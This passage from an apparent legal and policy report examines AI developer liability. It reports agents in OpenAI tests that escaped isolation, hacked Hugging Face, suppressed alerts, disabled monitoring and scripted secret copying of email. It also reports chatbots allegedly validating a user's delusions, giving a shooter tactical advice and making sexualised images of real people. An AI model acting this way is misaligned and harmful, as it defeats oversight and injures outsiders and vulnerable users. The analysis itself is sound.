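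A new California law, Assembly Bill 316, also prevents a company that developed or used an AI system from escaping liability by blaming the technology. The company can still argue that its own conduct did not cause the injury, or that others share the responsibility.

Hugging Face has not sued OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said on 31 July that the company would not take legal action at that time, although he thought there should be a way to hold AI companies accountable for such mistakes. Hugging Face's losses seem to have been modest, and OpenAI had by then offered the company special access to its models for defence. Other organisations or their customers could still sue. Weil would make developers strictly liable, so that these claimants would not have to prove carelessness.

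### Whether OpenAI could have foreseen it

Nguyen and colleagues object to companies, journalists and officials describing the agents as "rogue" or "misaligned". They argue that these words make the agents seem to be at fault and draw attention away from the people who set their goals and loosened their restrictions. An investigation that starts with why the model misbehaved may end up helping the company defend itself. They would start with the managers' decisions, and treat the break-in as an ordinary failure of safeguards that lasted 64 days, from the first warning on 26 May until OpenAI found the last running copy on 29 July. They also find it telling that OpenAI later fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes.

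OpenAI could reply that some of these failures were new. The agents used previously unreported software flaws, and they organised themselves into a large group although OpenAI had not given many of them a way to communicate. Weil also thinks the precautions were not obviously careless. OpenAI had rules against this kind of conduct, had trained its models to follow them, and had tried to isolate the test from the internet. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, says a negligence case would have to consider whether the break-in was an unforeseeable accident.

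This reply is much stronger for May than for July. OpenAI may have had no reason to expect the first agents to reach the internet. Once it had seen them do so, it could expect others to try, even if it could not guess which company they would reach. The court in *Kuciemba* likewise did not ask whether Victory could have predicted that Corby in particular would fall ill. OpenAI's strongest point is that the people who dealt with the July alert did not know what their colleagues had seen in May. But that was an internal communication failure, and Hugging Face had even less chance than OpenAI of correcting it.

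Nguyen and colleagues go too far when they describe a model's outputs as simply the result of human decisions. No one at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target, and the agents were back on the internet a day after the tests resumed, despite the repairs. Engineers need to understand why the models behaved this way to prevent it from happening again, but a court can decide whether managers should have stopped the test without that explanation.

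Each break-in of this kind also makes it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the next one. Calo thinks OpenAI could have relied on the lack of precedent, but that companies in later cases will not be able to.

### Inquiries and the California lawsuit

American states responded first. On 3 August the attorneys general of 15 states demanded an explanation from OpenAI and told it to stop the kind of testing that had led to the attack, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Later that month Alabama issued a subpoena to find out whether the company had broken the state's consumer protection laws, as Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports. Montana, Florida and California also opened inquiries, as did a US Senate subcommittee and the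 Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer protection agency.

On 1 October two senators, Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, proposed a bill that would make companies liable when their AI agents hack into other people's systems. *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* (Lopez, 2026) notes that this approach depends on knowing who owns the agent. California could sue OpenAI because it knew the agents were OpenAI's. It would have had nobody to sue if the agents had copied themselves to a rented server and nobody could trace them, though Lopez knows of no case where this has happened.

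California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, accuses the company of misleading the public about the safety of its testing and of allowing its agents to enter other people's systems, in breach of the state's unfair competition law. He also accuses it of creating a public nuisance, which in California means a harm that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) quotes him calling the attack "entirely foreseeable". No court has ruled on the claims.

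The public nuisance claim partly serves the same purpose as section 3 of Britain's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act. California can base it on the danger to businesses, public institutions and internet users in general, so it does not have to wait for each victim to come forward and prove a loss. California argues that this danger outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. OpenAI will presumably answer that developers find out which models are dangerous by testing them. Both could be right, because California is asking for better monitoring and more secure test environments, which a company could provide while still running the tests.

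According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta describes the attack as one of 80 known incidents. The number comes from OpenAI, which told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It does not mean 80 confirmed attacks on other organisations.

The state is asking for $2,500 per violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, which would not deter a large AI company. A court could count violations differently and reach a much higher figure. Bonta also wants OpenAI to hand over any profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it tests its models, and these demands could cost the company far more.

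OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to OpenAI's published reports and stronger safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The break-ins at Anthropic and Meta support his first point, but they don't show that OpenAI took reasonable care, since every company in an industry can be careless.

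### What the companies changed

OpenAI locked away the research model that had led the attack and tightened the isolation of its tests. It began using much more computing power to monitor what its agents write as they work, and centralised its response to such incidents. It also delayed some training, including its largest planned run, which stayed on hold until 28 August according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). These changes slowed OpenAI down and cost it money, and much of the benefit goes to organisations its agents might otherwise have reached.

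It is too early to say how well they work. In early October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. On 18 November it disclosed that another agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, as Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports. The agent never ran them. These disclosures show that the behaviour has continued, though they may also mean that OpenAI now detects more of it.

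Hugging Face now sells Nightwatch, a service that monitors a company's activity on the platform for signs of an attack. Clubic's *Après l'attaque par des agents IA* reports that the service draws on what Hugging Face learned while defending itself in July. Only customers on its business plan can buy it, because constant monitoring uses a lot of computing power. Businesses that might be the next targets will therefore pay some of the cost of guarding against other companies' agents.

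## People harmed by someone else's use of a chatbot

OpenAI was running its own models when they broke into Hugging Face. With a public chatbot, harm to other people comes through what a user does. The company has the user's messages and can refuse a request, close an account or call the police.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five pupils and an education assistant at the secondary school, and shot herself as police closed in.

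OpenAI had closed the Tumbler Ridge school shooter's ChatGPT account eight months before the shooting. According to CBS News' *OpenAI sued by families of school shooting victims in Canada's Tumbler Ridge*, the company confirmed that automated tools and human investigators had flagged the account. It had considered telling the police, but saw no credible risk of serious physical harm. In April its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting them. OpenAI has also acknowledged that the shooter later used a second account, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026).

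The dispute is about how much OpenAI knew and why it kept quiet. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026), teachers and pupils who survived allege that the automated system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and attack planning", that an internal safety team recommended going to the police, and that company leaders overruled the team to protect OpenAI's reputation. In a statement quoted in OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, denies that politics or public relations played any role.

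OpenAI could have reported her to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) or done more to keep her off the service. By its own figures, the ban achieved little. According to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026), the company's lawyers said she sent about 30 messages a day on average from January to October 2025, a period ending four months after the ban. They also said that none of her more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. OpenAI therefore had no particular victim to warn. It might have tried to reach her parents, since she had identified herself as a minor with mental health problems, according to the judge's account of the case.

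A warning might not have prevented the shooting. The police had already detained Van Rootselaar under mental health law, and the families allege that officers had temporarily removed guns from her home. Lawyers for Melody Bryant, an American charged with conspiring with Van Rootselaar, claim that the RCMP returned a gun that Van Rootselaar later used in the shooting. Global News' *Court filing claims RCMP allegedly returned gun later used in Tumbler Ridge* notes that this appears to contradict the RCMP's statement in February that it had never seized the main gun used at the school. Bryant has pleaded not guilty. Her lawyers also say that Van Rootselaar had told other people about her plans and that relatives and friends bought ammunition for her, according to CityNews' *Alleged Tumbler Ridge co-conspirator applies for release from jail* (2026). A report from OpenAI could have given the police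 a reason to look again at someone they already knew, but the families will have to show that it would probably have changed what the police did.

The families make a second claim, which doesn't depend on a warning. One suit, quoted in Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026), alleges that ChatGPT "deepened the Shooter's violent fixation". If ChatGPT's replies made an attack more likely, the families can argue that OpenAI itself added to the danger. They would then not need to show a special relationship, under the reasoning in *Kuciemba*, the COVID-19 case.

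The chats are therefore the most important evidence. The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) notes that in September *Mother Jones* published what it said were some of them, without disclosing its sources. On 3 December Jacqueline Scott Corley, the federal judge in charge of the suits, ordered most of the material to be made public, except passages such as instructions for making weapons. She gave the claimants until 8 December to file their complaints without the earlier deletions.

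There are now 41 suits, including the province's and the school district's. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blames OpenAI for walking away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). In November OpenAI asked Corley to dismiss all the suits. It argues that the American constitution protects chatbot conversations as free speech, that it had no duty to tell the police, and that ChatGPT is an online service to which product liability does not apply. It also wants the cases moved to British Columbia, and Corley has scheduled a hearing on that request for 17 December.

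### The killing of Suzanne Adams

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Eberson Adams, and then himself. They shared a house in Connecticut. He had spent hours a day talking to ChatGPT and had posted some of the conversations online.

Legal Newsline's *Murderer’s estate blames talks with ChatGPT for his crime* quotes ChatGPT's replies from lawyers' complaints. Soelberg's mother was upset when he switched off her printer, and ChatGPT allegedly told him the printer was there to watch him. When he voiced other suspicions, it allegedly replied, "Erik, you're not crazy", and called his vigilance fully justified. He came to believe that his mother and a friend of hers had tried to poison him through the air vents of his car.

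OpenAI had these messages on its servers, but the reported allegations are about the chatbot's design, not about managers ignoring a staff warning. The published chats do not show the man discussing killing his mother, according to NewsX's *Elon Musk Vs Sam Altman*. But those chats are incomplete, and the lawyers were still seeking the transcripts from his last days. A filter that searches for threats could easily miss the danger that a psychiatrist might well see in a man who thinks his mother is poisoning him.

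OpenAI could have trained the model to question such beliefs and to urge Soelberg to get help. The company says ChatGPT is designed to calm distressed users and direct them to support in the real world. If anyone there had recognised the danger, Adams was the obvious person to warn. Her family knew Soelberg was unwell but not how much he relied on ChatGPT, according to Storyboard18's *US lawsuit links ChatGPT to fatal shooting, sparks debate on AI accountability*, so a warning could have told them something new.

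Adams's estate sued OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft in a California state court in December 2025, and the court later combined the case with a dozen others. Soelberg's estate sued separately in federal court. OpenAI tried to have the federal suit thrown out as a duplicate, but Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* quotes his reasoning that a model might encourage harm to other people without encouraging self-harm in the same way. He did not decide whether ChatGPT contributed to either death.

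### Sexualised images made with Grok

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, a chatbot made by X's owner xAI, to alter photographs of real people so they appeared in underwear, bikinis or sexual poses. Most of the people were women, and some were children. Grok posted many of the pictures publicly, underneath the originals. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. The number of victims is less certain, because an image alone doesn't show whether its subject is real or gave consent.

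xAI had much better information than OpenAI had in the other two cases. It held the photograph, the request and the result, and it did not have to guess what the user would do next, because its own product made the harmful image. It could have refused such requests from the beginning. Warning the people in the pictures would have helped them less, since by then the images were already public.

On 9 January X allowed only paying subscribers to make images through Grok's replies. On 14 January it said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothes. Reuters reporters still obtained sexualised images from Grok afterwards. The writer Ashley St. Clair sued xAI the same month, alleging that Grok kept making such pictures of her after she asked it to stop. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. California's attorney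 general opened one into xAI two days later, and the European Commission followed on 26 January.

### The *Tarasoff* duty to protect

American law does not usually require anyone to protect a stranger from somebody else's violence. Therapists are an exception because of *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1976 California Supreme Court decision. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) explains the case and how it might apply to AI companies.

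Prosenjit Poddar, a psychiatric outpatient at a University of California hospital, told his doctors he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. They informed the campus police, who found him rational and let him go after he promised to stay away from her. He later killed her. Her parents sued, arguing that someone should have warned the family or confined Poddar.

The court held that a therapist who determines, or should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to a reasonably identifiable victim must take reasonable care to protect that person. California put the rule into a statute in 1985. Therapists can now satisfy it by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police. According to Lior, 29 American states impose such a duty, 17 allow therapists to warn without requiring it, and four do neither.

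The husband of one of the Tumbler Ridge victims invoked this duty in October 2026. OpenAI replied that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. This is a good argument under the statute, which covers only psychotherapists, but a weaker one against the reasoning behind the duty. In 1976, before the statute existed, the court derived the duty from the therapist's relationship with the patient and knowledge of the danger. Another court could find that a company that reads a user's messages and controls the account is in a similar position.

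### How well the duty fits chatbots

Therapists choose whom to treat, meet their patients and have training in mental illness. A reviewer at an AI company sees text from a stranger who may be lying, joking or writing a novel. Lior notes that even therapists have trouble predicting violence, which makes it hard to expect more of content moderators. But OpenAI had hired investigators to make this kind of judgement, and they had made one in Van Rootselaar's case. A duty limited to accounts that staff have already reviewed would demand less than a duty to find every dangerous user.

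The requirement of an identifiable victim also fits these cases badly. Van Rootselaar's chats apparently concerned violence but named no school, while Soelberg's named his mother but, as far as anyone has shown, contained no threat. Neither case combines a clear threat with a clear target, as *Tarasoff* did, and courts since then have disagreed about how specific the target must be. A named victim matters less if the company calls the police, who can visit the user without knowing whom she might attack. But the requirement also stops the duty from extending to the whole public, so a rule for chatbots that dropped it would need some other limit.

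Sometimes there is also no time for a warning. The man accused of the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University received tactical advice from ChatGPT just before it began, according to chat logs that *Mother Jones* obtained. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Even an immediate call to the police might have come too late. A refusal to give the advice would have taken effect at once, but the gunman would still have been armed.

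A duty that depends on what a company knows could also encourage it to avoid learning about dangers. In a suit against Google over his son's suicide, a father alleges that the company's systems flagged his son's account 38 times in five weeks and that Google never restricted it. If those flags help the father's case, another company might decide to stop flagging accounts. Lior thinks courts would reject such deliberate ignorance. The words "or should determine" in the *Tarasoff* rule would help them do so.

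### How many alerts would be false

Scale causes the greatest difficulty. If a therapist with 50 patients wrongly judged 1 in 10,000 patients dangerous each year, she would raise a false alarm about once in 200 years. A chatbot company with the same error rate and 100 million users would raise about 10,000 a year.

The following calculation uses invented numbers:

- 100 million people use a chatbot in a given year, and each counts once.
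- Twenty of them will carry out a serious attack and give some sign of it in their chats.
- An automatic filter flags 90% of those 20, and 1 in 10,000 of everyone else.
- Human reviewers refer 80% of the flagged attackers to the police, and 1% of the other flagged users.
- The police prevent half of the attacks they hear about.

The filter flags 18 future attackers and about 10,000 other people. If the company sent every flag to the police, about one report in 557 would concern an attacker. With human review, the company reports an average of 14.4 attackers and 100 other people, so about one report in eight concerns an attacker. The police prevent about seven attacks, or one for roughly every 14 mistaken reports.

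| Whom the company reports | Attackers reported | Others reported | Share who are attackers | Mistaken reports per attack prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone the filter flags | 18 | 10,000 | 0.2% | 1,111 |
| After review that passes on 1% of the others | 14.4 | 100 | 12.6% | 14 |
| After review that passes on 10% of the others | 14.4 | 1,000 | 1.4% | 139 |

The result depends heavily on how accurate the reviewers are. If they report 10% of harmless users instead of 1%, mistaken reports rise tenfold and the number of attacks prevented stays the same. Nobody outside the companies knows which rate is closer to the truth, and 1% may be optimistic, because trained clinicians predict violence poorly. The calculation also leaves out attackers who learn to hide their plans, and it treats all mistakes as equal. A phone call from a local officer harms an innocent person much less than an armed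 raid does, and some people reported by mistake may need help.

These numbers are a strong argument against sending automatic alerts straight to the police, but a much weaker one against reporting Van Rootselaar. Her account had gone through the filter and human review, and if the survivors' allegation is true, the reviewers recommended a report. Even a one-in-eight chance of a planned attack would justify calling officers who already knew her.

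### Privacy and loyalty to the user

A company that protects strangers by reporting its users may wrong those users. People tell chatbots about their marriages, illnesses and legal troubles, and often expect nobody else to read what they write. Therapists face the same conflict, but professional codes and the law of evidence protect what patients tell them. Chatbot users have much weaker protection, and Lior argues that this makes it easier to justify a duty to warn.

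Weak legal protection doesn't show that users have little to lose. Someone with violent thoughts who fears a police visit may stop talking about them, just as miners who mistrusted their employer may have avoided its free clinic. Bryant's lawyers say she worried that a report would provoke Van Rootselaar to act.

Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, would give users stronger rights against developers. He argues that developers become fiduciaries of people who use an assistant over a long period, because the developers control how it behaves and invite users to rely on it. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, must put another person's interests first because that person depends on their judgement. Developers would therefore owe these users loyalty, care, good faith and candour. Lange considers these duties weighty but not absolute, and does not work out how they compare with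 duties to strangers.

If courts accepted this view, it could help both sides in the Tumbler Ridge suits. Users would have a stronger claim to confidentiality. But a developer that owed its users loyalty and care would look more like a therapist, so it would be harder for OpenAI to argue that *Tarasoff* is irrelevant. A duty of candour would at least seem to require a company to tell users in advance what it might report.

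Lior also warns that a broad duty could push companies to monitor everyone, and that governments could misuse the data. In the United States, the Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the state, and a company legally compelled to search private messages may count as acting for the state. Courts could then exclude the evidence. Lior would confine the duty to chats a company's automatic systems have already flagged. She also suggests users could name an emergency contact. This would avoid involving the police but would not always be safe, since a teenager might well name her mother, and Van Rootselaar's mother was one of the victims.

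After an attack, protecting a user's privacy may also serve the company's own interests. OpenAI cited Canadian privacy considerations and an American law on stored communications when it asked Corley to keep the chats sealed, but she rejected both arguments. British Columbia's privacy commissioner is investigating how ChatGPT used personal information in its replies to Van Rootselaar, including whether those replies could have influenced her behaviour. The commissioner ordered OpenAI to hand over documents in September, and the company is challenging the order in court, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

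### Rules for calling the police

In August 2025, two months after it closed Van Rootselaar's account, OpenAI said publicly that it might refer a user to the police if human reviewers saw an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. It said it did not refer cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy. In late February 2026 it told the Canadian government that it had loosened its criteria for referrals. A user no longer has to reveal a target, a method and a time before staff can refer them to the police, and OpenAI said it would have reported Van Rootselaar's account under the new rules. It has also promised to get better at spotting banned users who return.

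The new criteria address the weakness that the shooting exposed, since few people planning an attack will describe all of it to a chatbot. But the criteria will also produce more mistaken reports. To judge whether the benefit outweighs those mistakes, outsiders would need to know how many users OpenAI refers to the police and what the police find. The families cannot use the change to prove that the old rule was careless, because American federal courts generally exclude later safety improvements as evidence of negligence to avoid discouraging companies from making them.

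American law mostly permits such reports rather than requiring them. The Stored Communications Act lets the providers it covers give messages to American authorities if the providers believe in good faith that an emergency threatens death or serious injury. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. It does not require operators to warn anyone a user might attack.

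The law is stricter about images. American online services must report child sexual abuse material when they become aware of it, though they don't have to search for it. Under the Take It Down Act of 2025, platforms must also remove intimate images published without consent, including ones made with AI, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. That requirement took effect in May 2026, so people whose pictures Grok altered that January could not use it at the time. These rules are easier to apply than a duty to warn, because a reviewer can usually see what is wrong with an image but has to guess what the writer of a violent message will do.

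## AI safety commitments that depend on what rivals do

A person ChatGPT refuses to help can ask another company's chatbot or run an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its trained parameters. Anyone can copy such a model and retrain it not to refuse, and nobody can recall the copies. If the same help is easy to get elsewhere, a company's heavy spending on safeguards may do little to protect the public. Several developers have therefore made some of their safety promises depend on what competitors do.

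### How much harm one company's safeguards prevent

When a company blocks misuse of its model, some of that misuse stops and the rest moves to another supplier. Displacement is the share that moves:

harm avoided = harm without the safeguard × share blocked × (1 − displacement)

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that people would use an unprotected model to commit 100 harmful acts a year. The company's safeguards block 90% of the attempts, but 80% of the people blocked get the same help elsewhere. The safeguards therefore block 90 attempts a year but prevent only 100 × 0.9 × (1 − 0.8) = 18 harmful acts.

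| Displacement | Harmful acts avoided, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 90 |
| 20% | 72 |
| 50% | 45 |
| 80% | 18 |
| 95% | 4.5 |
| 100% | 0 |

When most blocked attempts succeed through a rival's product instead, better safeguards at one company achieve little. If 80% do so, blocking 99% of attempts instead of 90% would raise the number prevented overall from 18 to 19.8 per 100. Reducing that 80% to 70%, while still blocking 90% of attempts, would raise the number to 27, so the company might do more good by persuading a rival to adopt safeguards than by perfecting its own.

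Displacement is hard to measure because a company doesn't see what people do after it turns them away. It also varies with the type of misuse. Someone determined to build a weapon may try every model available. Many of the X users who asked Grok to undress strangers in photographs were using a tool they already had, and some would probably not have bothered to install another. The formula also assumes that the substitute is equally good, but a weaker model may be less helpful.

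Accidents are different because nobody is trying to cause them, so nobody turns to another supplier when a company prevents them. If OpenAI had stopped its agents from breaking into Hugging Face, no other company's agents would have done it instead. Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother after ChatGPT allegedly encouraged his delusions, probably would not have looked for a more agreeable chatbot if ChatGPT had questioned them. A company therefore cannot excuse weak precautions against such harms by pointing to its competitors.

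### The comparison with vaccination

The benefit of one company's safeguards also depends on how many others have them. Suppose five companies' models each account for 20 of the 100 harmful acts, and safeguards block 90% of attempts on a company's own model. As long as at least one company has no safeguards, 80% of the people blocked elsewhere succeed by using an unprotected model. Once all five have safeguards, everyone who is blocked gives up.

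| Companies with safeguards | Attempts blocked | Harmful acts avoided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 36 | 7.2 |
| 3 | 54 | 10.8 |
| 4 | 72 | 14.4 |
| 5 | 90 | 90 |

Each of the first four companies prevents 3.6 harmful acts, and the fifth prevents another 75.6. In real life the fifth company's figure would be lower, because some people would keep trying until one of the five models complied. Even so, one unprotected model can undo most of what the other companies achieve.

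Safeguards on AI models resemble vaccination in that they protect outsiders and work better when more take part, but each participant is tempted to rely on the others. Vaccinating enough people can produce herd immunity because a virus spreads through the contacts people happen to have. Safeguards may have no comparable threshold until almost every capable model has them, because a person who wants help with an attack can search for the one model that will give it.

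Vaccination also protects the person who gets it, whatever the neighbours do. A developer that refuses to help a poisoner mainly protects strangers, although it may also avoid lawsuits and bad publicity. People who put off vaccination can still get it later, but a developer cannot add safeguards to copies of an open-weight model that others have already downloaded.

### The value of a few months' lead

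Displacement is low while no other model can give the same help. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best models. Suppose the 100 harmful acts are spread evenly over a year, and displacement is zero for the first four months and 80% after that. The safeguards then prevent 30 acts in the first four months and 12 in the other eight. The total is 42, compared with 18 if displacement were 80% all year. With an eight-month lead, they would prevent 66.

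The lead is also more useful if other people use the time to prepare, for example by repairing software that the new model could attack. The four-month estimate is general, and the gap for a particular dangerous skill could be longer or shorter. A rival that keeps its model's parameters private might catch up sooner than open-weight developers and release the same capability with weaker safeguards.

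### What the companies have promised

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities call for which safeguards. Anthropic introduced its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, promising to pause development and release if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, does not include that promise. Anthropic did not lower any of its existing protections, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research institute GovAI.

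Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, continues to separate the measures the company plans to take whatever its rivals do from those it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic will not promise to follow the industry recommendations alone, but it expects to meet them for models that could help someone with basic scientific training make a known type of chemical or biological weapon.

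The gap is wider for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. Anthropic thinks the industry would probably need security close to level 4 on a five-level scale devised by RAND, an American research organisation. Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as its current ones to more kinds of use, and to advise policymakers on how to detect and respond to the threats.

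In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it might relax the requirements of its Preparedness Framework if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had really changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, to check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

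In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind recommended some protections to the whole industry. It warned that its own adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

| Company | What its rivals do | What the company says it will do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None will soon have a "highly capable" model, while Anthropic has one or is about to | Delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
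| Anthropic | All those with such a model, or about to have one, can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained | Delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good |
| Anthropic | One adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| OpenAI | One releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Possibly relax its own requirements, under the conditions above |
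| Google DeepMind | Others do not adopt similar measures | Possibly not adopt some of its own |

Anthropic's promise to delay applies only if its rivals are far behind or all of them are careful. The promise does not cover the situation Anthropic worries about most, in which a careless rival is close behind. Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and it revised the policy in April 2026 to make clear that it remains free to do so. Because pausing in those cases is optional, outsiders cannot hold it to that as they could to a promise. Anthropic also concedes that it will often be unable to tell which situation it is in, because developers keep much of their research secret.

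OpenAI's check on overall risk has a different weakness, which is that companies could drop their safeguards one by one because each has little effect alone. In the example with five companies, once one has no safeguards, each of the others prevents only 3.6 of the 100 harmful acts. Each could reasonably conclude that dropping its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total. If all four did so, there would be 14.4 more harmful acts, and restoring full protection would require five companies to add safeguards instead of one. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective should limit this, but even weak safeguards are more protective than none.

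*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) examines who makes these decisions at OpenAI. An internal safety group recommends safeguards, but the chief executive, or someone he designates, can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. The researchers conclude that the framework allows the chief executive to deploy more dangerous systems, especially if other developers do so. They studied the wording of the policy, which cannot show how OpenAI would use this freedom.

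Smaller companies' policies also contain such clauses. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Several companies measured their risk relative to competitors, which the researchers warn could weaken standards across the industry. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most could improve a great deal by adopting safeguards that other companies already use.

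The wording may also matter in court. A California law, SB 53, allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer of its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. It would be hard to show that a company had broken its word when it had promised only to "consider" a pause, or to act if it had strong evidence about its rivals.

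### Whether a careful company should stop alone

Anthropic argues that the public is exposed to the combined risk from all developers, so a policy that considers only one company's models can backfire. If a careful company paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace of AI development. The company that paused would also no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

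In its explanation of the February changes, Anthropic (2026) adds that some protections may be impossible for one company to provide. RAND's highest security level, level 5, is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the world's most capable hackers. RAND considers it "currently not possible" and expects it would require help from national security agencies. This is a good reason not to promise level 5 security, but a weaker reason to drop a promise to pause, because a company that cannot secure a model can still decide not to build it.

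The argument about losing influence is more relevant to a pause, but it works only if rivals are close behind and less careful. Every developer has a motive to believe that about its competitors. Anthropic's safety research would also have to reduce the risk by more than its participation in the race increases it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledges part of this problem in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He thinks the leading company has the most power to raise its rivals' standards but also accelerates the field by being ahead.

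Conditional promises can also leave everyone waiting. Suppose three companies each promise to meet a high standard once both of the others do. If all three start with weak safeguards, they can keep their promises without improving. The same promise gives each company a reason to keep strong safeguards if all three already have them. A conditional commitment can therefore help preserve a good standard, but someone has to establish it first, without a guarantee that others will follow.

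Companies could also cite one another when they weaken their commitments. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared. Since then Anthropic, whose framework scored highest in the comparison by Stelling and colleagues, has dropped its promise to pause. A less careful developer can now point out that even Anthropic considers such a promise unrealistic for a single company.

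Anthropic's rules require it to publish its reasoning if it decides that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, but continues partly because rivals would pose that risk anyway. It must compare its safeguards with its competitors', set out the benefits of continuing, and report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that chooses some of the directors, must both approve the decision. These rules would not prevent Anthropic from continuing, but they would help outsiders judge its decision.

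### Evidence that commitments spread

A safeguard that achieves little at one company can achieve much more if other companies copy it. In the example with five companies, the first company's safeguards prevent 3.6 harmful acts. If those safeguards led the other four companies to follow, the first company would deserve part of the credit for preventing all 90.

Anthropic says its original policy influenced its rivals, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. OpenAI's first framework came out in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind's followed in May 2024. The timing is consistent with Anthropic's claim, though companies facing the same risks could have had the same idea independently. Coggins and colleagues offer more direct evidence of influence, noting that OpenAI cites documents from Anthropic and Meta to justify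 some of the principles in its 2025 framework.

Governments were also pressing for such policies. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and the 12 that Stelling and colleagues examined came out afterwards. California, New York and the European Union have since added framework requirements to their laws or codes of practice. Anthropic says the voluntary policies helped inform these rules. If so, Anthropic's early commitment may have had its largest effect through legislation, which also applies to companies that would not have copied the commitment.

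Amodei describes how hiring can spread good practices. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such conversations, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is an anecdote from someone with an interest in the conclusion, but it is plausible because companies compete hard for researchers. It also suggests that the commitments most likely to spread are those a rival can adopt without falling behind, such as publishing a framework or installing a filter. A pause is less likely to spread because it would set the rival back.

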